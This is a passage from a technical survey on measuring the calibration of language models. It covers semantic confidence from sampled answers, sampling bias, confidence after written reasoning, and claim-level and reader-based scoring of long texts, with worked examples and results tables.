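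The examples may also help a model recognise which dataset a question comes from. Suppose its confidence is 0.70 on two equally large sets of questions, and it is right on 80% of one and 60% of the other. It looks calibrated on the two sets combined but not on either one alone. To be calibrated on both, it has to tell them apart. Nakkiran and colleagues think this was easy for their four datasets, which are very different from each other, and five examples from the same dataset would make it easier still. Users usually don't provide that information with their questions.

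#### The grouping model

Suppose a model dates a painting to "1642" in 24 of 50 samples, "the early 1640s" in 12 and "1640" in 14. A strict rule that counts the first two answers as different gives the leading answer a confidence of 0.48, while a lenient rule that counts them as the same gives 0.72. If the leading answer to such questions is right 60% of the time, the model looks underconfident by 0.12 under the strict rule and overconfident by 0.12 under the lenient rule.

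The theorem holds for any rule, as long as the same rule groups the reference answer and the model's replies. Even a useless rule can therefore produce a good result, so how meaningful the result is depends on the grouping. For example, if B puts every reply in a single class, confidence and accuracy are both 1 and the model is perfectly calibrated.

For concise answers on the mathematical tests, a program extracted and compared the numbers without using a language model, and the base models were still calibrated. So the grouping model can't explain the whole result, though it could have affected the figures for TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

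#### Questions unlike the training data

Strictly, the theory applies only if the model was trained on the same distribution of questions as the test. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data are so large and varied that a base model behaves as if this were true for ordinary questions. They expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions in the training data favour wrong answers, but they didn't test this.

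Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, using large base models and lettered options. This finding doesn't contradict the theory, because the formats differ and because the theory describes some conditions under which calibration should appear, while allowing that it may appear under others. Still, the requirement that questions resemble the training data is loose. Unless testers can decide in advance which questions are similar enough, they can explain away any failure by saying the questions were too different.

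#### Temperature

Samples reflect the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1. A lower temperature concentrates samples on likely answers, which tends to raise semantic confidence. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* adjusts the temperature to improve semantic calibration. If a base model is already calibrated at temperature 1, sampling at a lower temperature would make it overconfident.

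### Error from a finite number of samples

Counting answers in a sample also biases the confidence estimate upward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, so its true semantic confidence is 0.50. One answer will usually appear more often by chance, and the tester reports the share of the more frequent answer. This share averages 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50. The bias can be larger in relative terms when a model has many candidate answers. With 100 equally likely answers, the most frequent one in 50 samples will typically appear three times, giving a confidence of 0.06 instead of 0.01.

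Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, analyse this bias and propose an alternative. They call the general approach Sem-ECE. The usual version picks the most frequent answer and takes its share of the same samples as the confidence. Their held-out version picks the answer from one group of samples and measures its share in another:

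$$\hat c_{\text{same}} = \max_k \hat\pi_N(k), \qquad \hat c_{\text{held-out}} = \hat\pi_E(\hat k_N)$$

Here N and E are the two groups, hats mark shares counted in a sample, and k̂<sub>N</sub> is the most frequent answer in N. Since the samples in E aren't used to choose the answer, the choice no longer biases its share in E upward.

The held-out version has a smaller problem in the opposite direction. If the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely answer will sometimes be more common in the first group, and its share of the second group will then average about 0.45. With 25 samples in each group, the confidence averages about 0.52, compared with about 0.57 for the same-sample version using all 50. Both approach 0.55 as the number of samples grows, and both need far fewer samples to be accurate when one answer is much more likely than the others.

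A lower ECE from the held-out version isn't always a better estimate, since lower confidence alone makes an overconfident model look better calibrated. Wang, Xiao and colleagues consider a case where 50 samples are used to choose the answer and two answers take nearly all the probability. They calculate that the held-out version is then closer to the true ECE only if the two answers' probabilities differ by less than about 0.09. If the difference is somewhat larger, the held-out version still gives the lower ECE but is further from the true value.

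They tested both versions on five commercial chat models with 50 samples per question. The held-out figures are averages over ten random divisions of those samples into halves. These are the results on SimpleQA:

| Chat model | Accuracy | ECE, same samples | ECE, held-out | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.515 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.203 |
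| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.377 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 22.9% | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.606 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.522 | 0.512 | 0.602 |

The held-out version gave a lower ECE for every model here, and also on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions. But the difference was never more than 0.02, so sampling bias is a minor part of these models' calibration error. Most of the error comes from models repeating the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average semantic confidence of 0.835 on SimpleQA, although it was right on less than half the questions. The confidence it stated in words was better calibrated than its semantic confidence, which was true of only three of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

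Agreement among samples also did not fall on harder questions. If GPT-5.4 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 0.53 on SimpleQA and 0.57 on Humanity's Last Exam, where its accuracy was 10.1%.

Nakkiran and colleagues used the same-sample version, so their confidence figures are slightly too high. With 50 samples, the bias is about 0.06 when two answers are tied and much smaller when one answer has a clear lead. Correcting this could matter for individual base models with errors of 0.02 or 0.03, but the bias is too small to account for the difference between them and the worst chat models.

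### Replication

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested only chat models. Their results agree with the earlier study's finding that chat models are often overconfident about meanings, but they don't test its finding about base models. GPT-5.4 also grouped the replies, including its own. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, used the same procedure on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This isn't an independent estimate of how common the problem is, because the two papers share several authors and Jin and colleagues chose the four models partly because they were poorly calibrated.

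No independent replication of the base-model result seems to have appeared yet. The nearest comparison is by Tan and colleagues, who found that base models' scores for chat models' short answers were much less well calibrated on some question sets than on TriviaQA. But those scores were token averages, which can be too high even if the base models' semantic confidence is well calibrated. Sampling the base models' own answers to the same questions would show whether it is.

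## Long answers: written reasoning and texts with many claims

A long reply may work towards one answer that a tester can check, such as the result of a calculation, or it may make many claims with no single right answer, as a biography does. A calculation needs only one confidence score, but it is hard to find a number in the text that reflects the model's uncertainty. For a biography, the tester must first decide which statements to score. Nearly all the evidence on long replies comes from chat models.

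### Reading confidence after the reasoning

Suppose a model is asked for the cost of 24 tickets at £17 each and writes, "24 × 17 = 398, so the total cost is £398." The right answer is £408. The model may have given 398 a probability of only 0.55 when it did the multiplication. When it states the total, it only has to copy a number already in the text, so the probability of the second "398" may be 0.999. That probability shows how well the answer follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

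Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured the effect on five small chat and reasoning models, using three sets of mathematical word problems. They computed the average probability of the answer tokens alone and of all the tokens in the reply, including the reasoning. They also tested P(True) and a method based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in repeated passes over the same reply and measures how much the probabilities at the answer change. These are some of their results on GSM8K and the harder GSMHard:

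| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole reply | ECE, P(True) | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
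| Qwen3 8B Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

On both tests, the ECE of Qwen3 8B's answer tokens equals 1 minus its accuracy. The model must have given its final answer a probability of almost 1 on nearly every problem, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Averaging token probability over the whole reply gave a lower ECE than using the answer tokens alone in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences in token probability that build up over a solution. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the averages for right and wrong solutions start out similar and diverge as the reasoning proceeds.

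But the whole-reply average barely changes with the difficulty of the test. For Llama 3.2 3B, average confidence (estimated as accuracy plus ECE) is 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.89 on both GSMHard and the easier SVAMP. Accuracy on these tests ranges from 25.8% to 82.0%. The score therefore looks well calibrated mainly on tests where the model happens to be right 80% to 90% of the time.

Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. However, it needs about five extra passes, and Ma and colleagues tuned the dropout rate for each model and dataset, which gave it an advantage over the untuned scores.

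Labelled examples can be used to correct even the confidence taken from answer tokens. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps confidence to accuracy with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. On GSMHard, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064, and 50 examples were often enough for a large improvement. How well the correction works depends on the difficulty of the examples. A curve fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189.

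Training also affects where in the reasoning the token probabilities are informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. One version learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, one by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, and one by distillation, which trained it to match the larger model's token probabilities on the smaller model's own attempts. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and took a majority vote, either among all of them or among the most confident tenth.

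Keeping only the most confident solutions raised the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT version's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled version's from 58.5% to 53.5%. In the later part of the distilled version's reasoning, wrong solutions could look more confident than right ones. Averaging confidence over the whole reply mixes such stretches with more reliable ones. The confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is. It isn't a probability of being right, so the results concern how well the score ranks solutions rather than whether it is calibrated. The starting model was also already a chat model, so the experiment doesn't compare base and chat models.

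### Agreement among long solutions

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* describes a larger benchmark of open models from five developers. Only the first of its two experiments included base models. That experiment used four multiple-choice question sets, from MMLU to GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before giving a letter, and the other models gave a letter directly.

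Instruction tuning worsened the calibration of the letter probabilities in most model families. Many chat models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, which the researchers call polarisation. Mistral's models were an exception. The prompt suited chat models, which gave the four letters 99% of their probability on average, compared with 24% for base models. A different prompt would have raised the base models' share to 59%. The choice of prompt probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers renormalised the probabilities over the letters and base models still tended to be better calibrated.

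Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral concentrated their probability on one final letter. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models spread theirs more widely, and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. The researchers noticed that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 weigh several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one early. That may also be why Qwen3's letters looked so different from its answer tokens in the tests by Ma and colleagues. Reasoning about a lettered question can end with two options still open, whereas a calculation has usually produced its result before the model states the final answer.

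For the second experiment, the researchers sampled ten long solutions per prompt from 12 chat and reasoning models, for a total of 685,000 replies. They left out base models because these didn't handle the long tasks well enough. The average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA.

Stated confidence and P(True) mostly clustered at high values, with little relation to accuracy. A third score, claim-conditioned probability, multiplies together a confidence for each token, so it shrinks as answers get longer. With 0.99 per token, it would be 0.06 after 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion after 2,403. Only agreement among the ten solutions rose reliably with accuracy, and the researchers conclude that semantic calibration persists in long reasoning.

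That seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that chat models were underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned first, but the two studies score agreement differently. Nakkiran and colleagues scored only the most frequent answer, while the benchmark scores every reply by the share of samples that agree with it. On multiple-choice questions, the benchmark also presents each option in a separate prompt, so three quarters of the judgments concern wrong options, many of them easy to reject.

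A model could reject a question's three wrong options in all ten samples but accept the right option in only six. Its 30 rejections of wrong options would all be correct, with confidence 1. Its six acceptances would be correct with confidence 0.6, and its four mistaken rejections would have confidence 0.4. If every question went this way, the ECE would be 0.40 on right options alone but 0.10 over all 40 judgments. The arithmetic sets are a better test because they have no easy rejections of this kind.

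The benchmark's main summary, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also more lenient than ECE. The correlation would be perfect for a model with accuracies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The paper charts ECE separately. The result is good evidence that agreement contains useful information after long reasoning, but weaker evidence that agreement equals the chance of being right.

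### Scoring a text claim by claim

Most work on texts with many claims builds on FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which splits a text into atomic claims, each stating one piece of information, and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. To measure calibration, a tester also needs a confidence for each claim. *DECK* (2026) describes getting it either by counting how many other sampled texts contain the same claim or by using the token probabilities of the words that express it. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model instead states a confidence for every claim. The tester then pools the claims from all the texts and calculates ECE as usual.

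Take a short biography of the mathematician Emmy Noether in which a model makes five claims:

| Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a mathematician | 0.9 | yes |
| She was born in Erlangen | 0.9 | yes |
| She taught at Göttingen | 0.9 | yes |
| She moved to Oxford in 1933 | 0.6 | no |
| She taught at Oxford until her death | 0.6 | no |

Noether actually moved to Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania in 1933. The three claims at 0.9 confidence are all right, which leaves a gap of 0.1, and the two at 0.6 are all wrong, which leaves a gap of 0.6. Weighting each gap by its share of the claims gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. Five claims are far too few to judge a model, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands.

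#### Choosing the claims

Splitting the same text into claims differently can lower the ECE without making the model any better calibrated. For example, "She moved to Oxford in 1933" contains a right date and a wrong place. If these count as two claims with a confidence of 0.6 each, ECE falls to 0.18. If the tester instead splits the first three claims into six equally safe ones, ECE falls to 0.225.

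Automatic splitting can produce many such safe claims. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* left claim-level methods out of its benchmark partly because its prompts often extracted tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims from one scientific answer. *LoVeC* (2025) describes giving each whole sentence a factuality score between 0 and 1. A half-right sentence can then get a middling score, but readers can't tell from the score which part is wrong.

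#### Claims that depend on each other

The last claim about Noether can be right only if the previous one is. Suppose the model's evidence gives a 60% chance that she moved to Oxford and a 90% chance that, if she did, she taught there until her death. The last claim is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. But the model generates that claim's tokens after text that already places her at Oxford, so it will give them a probability of about 0.9. A score taken from those tokens is too high by about 0.36, even though the model's probabilities for both claims fit the evidence.

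Counting claims across sampled biographies avoids this, because she would go somewhere else in about 40% of the samples. This method requires matching claims whose wording or order varies between samples, which *DECK* lists as an open problem.

Dependence between claims in the same text also makes the results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent claims. If 500 biographies contain 20 claims each, and the correctness of any two claims in the same biography has a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 claims give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 3,400 independent ones.

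#### Leaving out doubtful claims

If the model omits the two claims about Oxford, the biography's accuracy rises from 60% to 100% and its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10. But a reader who wanted to know about Noether's later career learns nothing about it. *Think Through Uncertainty* deliberately drops low-confidence claims, although it also aims for texts that answer the question fully.

Omitting doubtful claims improves ECE when those claims are also the most overconfident, as they are here. If claims at every confidence level are right as often as their confidence implies, omitting the doubtful ones leaves the rest just as well calibrated. Because omission can improve ECE, a claim-level ECE needs an accompanying measure of how much the text covers.

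#### Tests with exact answers

The claim checking can also go wrong. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses 300 texts in each of eight categories, such as films and landmarks. GPT-4o labels the claims, so any mistakes it makes count as the tested model's errors or successes. Several of the paper's confidence scores, such as the highest token entropy in a claim, are not probabilities, so they can rank claims but can't be compared directly with accuracy.

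*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids both the splitting and the judge. It uses generated tasks with exactly one right long output, such as the product of two matrices. Each number in the matrix is a unit, and it is right only if it matches exactly. Unlike a biography, these tasks have a list of required units, so the paper could also check for omission by comparing the share of the model's units that were right with the share of required units that it produced. The two shares had a correlation of 0.98, so omission evidently mattered little on these tasks.

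Across more than 50 models, token-based confidence often failed to separate correct units from incorrect ones, though it did better on whole lines. Amit and colleagues also distinguish ranking across all texts from ranking within one text, which is what someone checking a single document needs. A model's confidence may be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones without indicating which part of a particular answer is wrong.

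The researchers then changed individual units while the model was still writing. Whether later units were right depended mainly on how much of the answer so far was right, and less on the part just before them. Accuracy also declined as the answer grew longer, but only up to a point. Reasoning improved accuracy but made the ranking of units worse. These findings compare models with and without reasoning, and don't show what chat tuning does to a base model.

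### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration by what a reader would forecast after reading the text, so the text doesn't need to be split into separate claims. For example, a doctor reads a model's note on a patient, which gives a 75% likelihood that the symptoms indicate deconditioning (a loss of fitness through inactivity) and a 25% likelihood that they indicate asthma. The doctor then uses these probabilities to choose a treatment.

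Let x be a question the reader faces later, z the text, and f(x, z) the reader's probabilities for the possible answers. If ŷ is the answer the reader thinks most likely and y is the right one, the text's author is calibrated for this reader when

$$P\bigl(y = \hat{y} \mid f(x,z)_{\hat{y}} = \beta\bigr) = \beta$$

for every confidence β. Of the diagnoses that doctors consider 75% likely after reading such notes, 75% should be right. The result depends on the reader as well as the model, since two people may take "fairly sure" to mean different probabilities. A claim that the model leaves out also no longer disappears from the test. If the note names no diagnosis, the doctor has to guess, and the forecasts become less accurate.

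Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a base model, to write such texts. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another language model merge them into one, with confidences based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named Alt-J as the band behind a song and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph would give those percentages. After SFT on these paragraphs, they applied reinforcement learning with the reward

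$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. Two models trained to imitate readers supplied the forecasts: one listed the possible answers it found in the text, and the other gave each answer a probability.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce overconfidence if the reward depends on the model's probabilities. As with the next-token loss, the model then gets the best average result when its probabilities match the evidence. A reward for correct answers instead favours always picking the more likely answer.

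The main comparison was with a version of Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning to be factually accurate, without stating confidence. Readers of the calibrated version's text had a clearly lower ECE, at the same or better accuracy. This held on TriviaQA with both human and simulated readers, and with simulated readers on three other question sets, two of them scientific. The calibrated version's ECE was comparable to that of GPT-4 baselines, though GPT-4 was far more accurate. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the test doesn't show how people would combine the text with their own knowledge.

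#### Biographies with stated confidence

Band and colleagues also tested the models on biographies of 500 people, without training them for that task. This time they used Claude 2 to split the texts into claims, remove the subjective ones, check the rest against Wikipedia and convert phrases of doubt into probabilities with the help of a human survey. The models trained to state their confidence had lower ECE and higher accuracy than those that weren't.

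Some of the gain in accuracy may come from vaguer writing. Band and colleagues note that a larger share of their models' claims are imprecise, and these still count as correct. In one example, the model trained for accuracy writes that the racing car designer Rory Byrne joined the Williams team in 1981. The calibrated model gives a 50% likelihood that he designed cars for "teams like Williams, Benetton, and Lotus". Splitting that text into claims requires deciding whether it contains one claim or three, and what would make the whole correct.

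The experiment offers some indirect evidence about base models, though it doesn't compare the calibration of a base model with that of its chat version. The confidences used in SFT came from how often the base model repeated a claim, and the model trained on them was fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA even before reinforcement learning. The frequency with which the base model repeated claims must therefore have contained useful information.

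### A direct comparison of the formats

In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) concluded that multiple choice was the least reliable of three formats, which seems to contradict much of the evidence in favour of letters. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on Chinese questions about maternity and infant care. ECE was 0.426 with four options, 0.304 with "long-form" answers and 0.276 with yes/no answers. The "long-form" answers were short, since the prompt asked for one sentence.

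The confidence was not a letter probability either. Li and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and computed the average log probability of the tokens in each. If ℓ is that average, the confidence in answer i was

$$c_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

where the sum covers up to four different answers from the samples. The term e<sup>ℓ</sup> is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the samples contain two answers with means of 0.9 and 0.6, their confidences are 0.6 and 0.4, even if the first appeared four times and the second once. If all the samples give the same answer, its confidence is 1 however improbable its tokens were.

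Li and colleagues applied this formula differently to the two formats. In multiple choice, they added up the confidences of all answers that chose the same option. For written sentences, they had a person label each distinct answer separately. If the samples contain three wordings of one fact with equal means, and each wording counts as a distinct answer, each gets a confidence of 1/3. An overconfident model would then look better calibrated only because sentences vary more than option letters.

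Li and colleagues always put the right answer last when they measured ECE, which probably also hurt the multiple-choice results. When they tested option order, GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 20.3% of these questions right with the answer last, which is worse than guessing. In their separate comparison of 100 questions, accuracy was higher with options than without.

The measurements are also noisy. Li and colleagues used 100 bins for only 344 questions. If a bin holds three predictions with a confidence of 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model will have an average gap of 0.25 there by chance. With three options instead of four, the multiple-choice ECE fell to 0.329, close to the value for sentences, and with two it rose to 0.414. The difference between formats is therefore not much larger than the changes from removing an option. The test also covered just one chat model and no base models.
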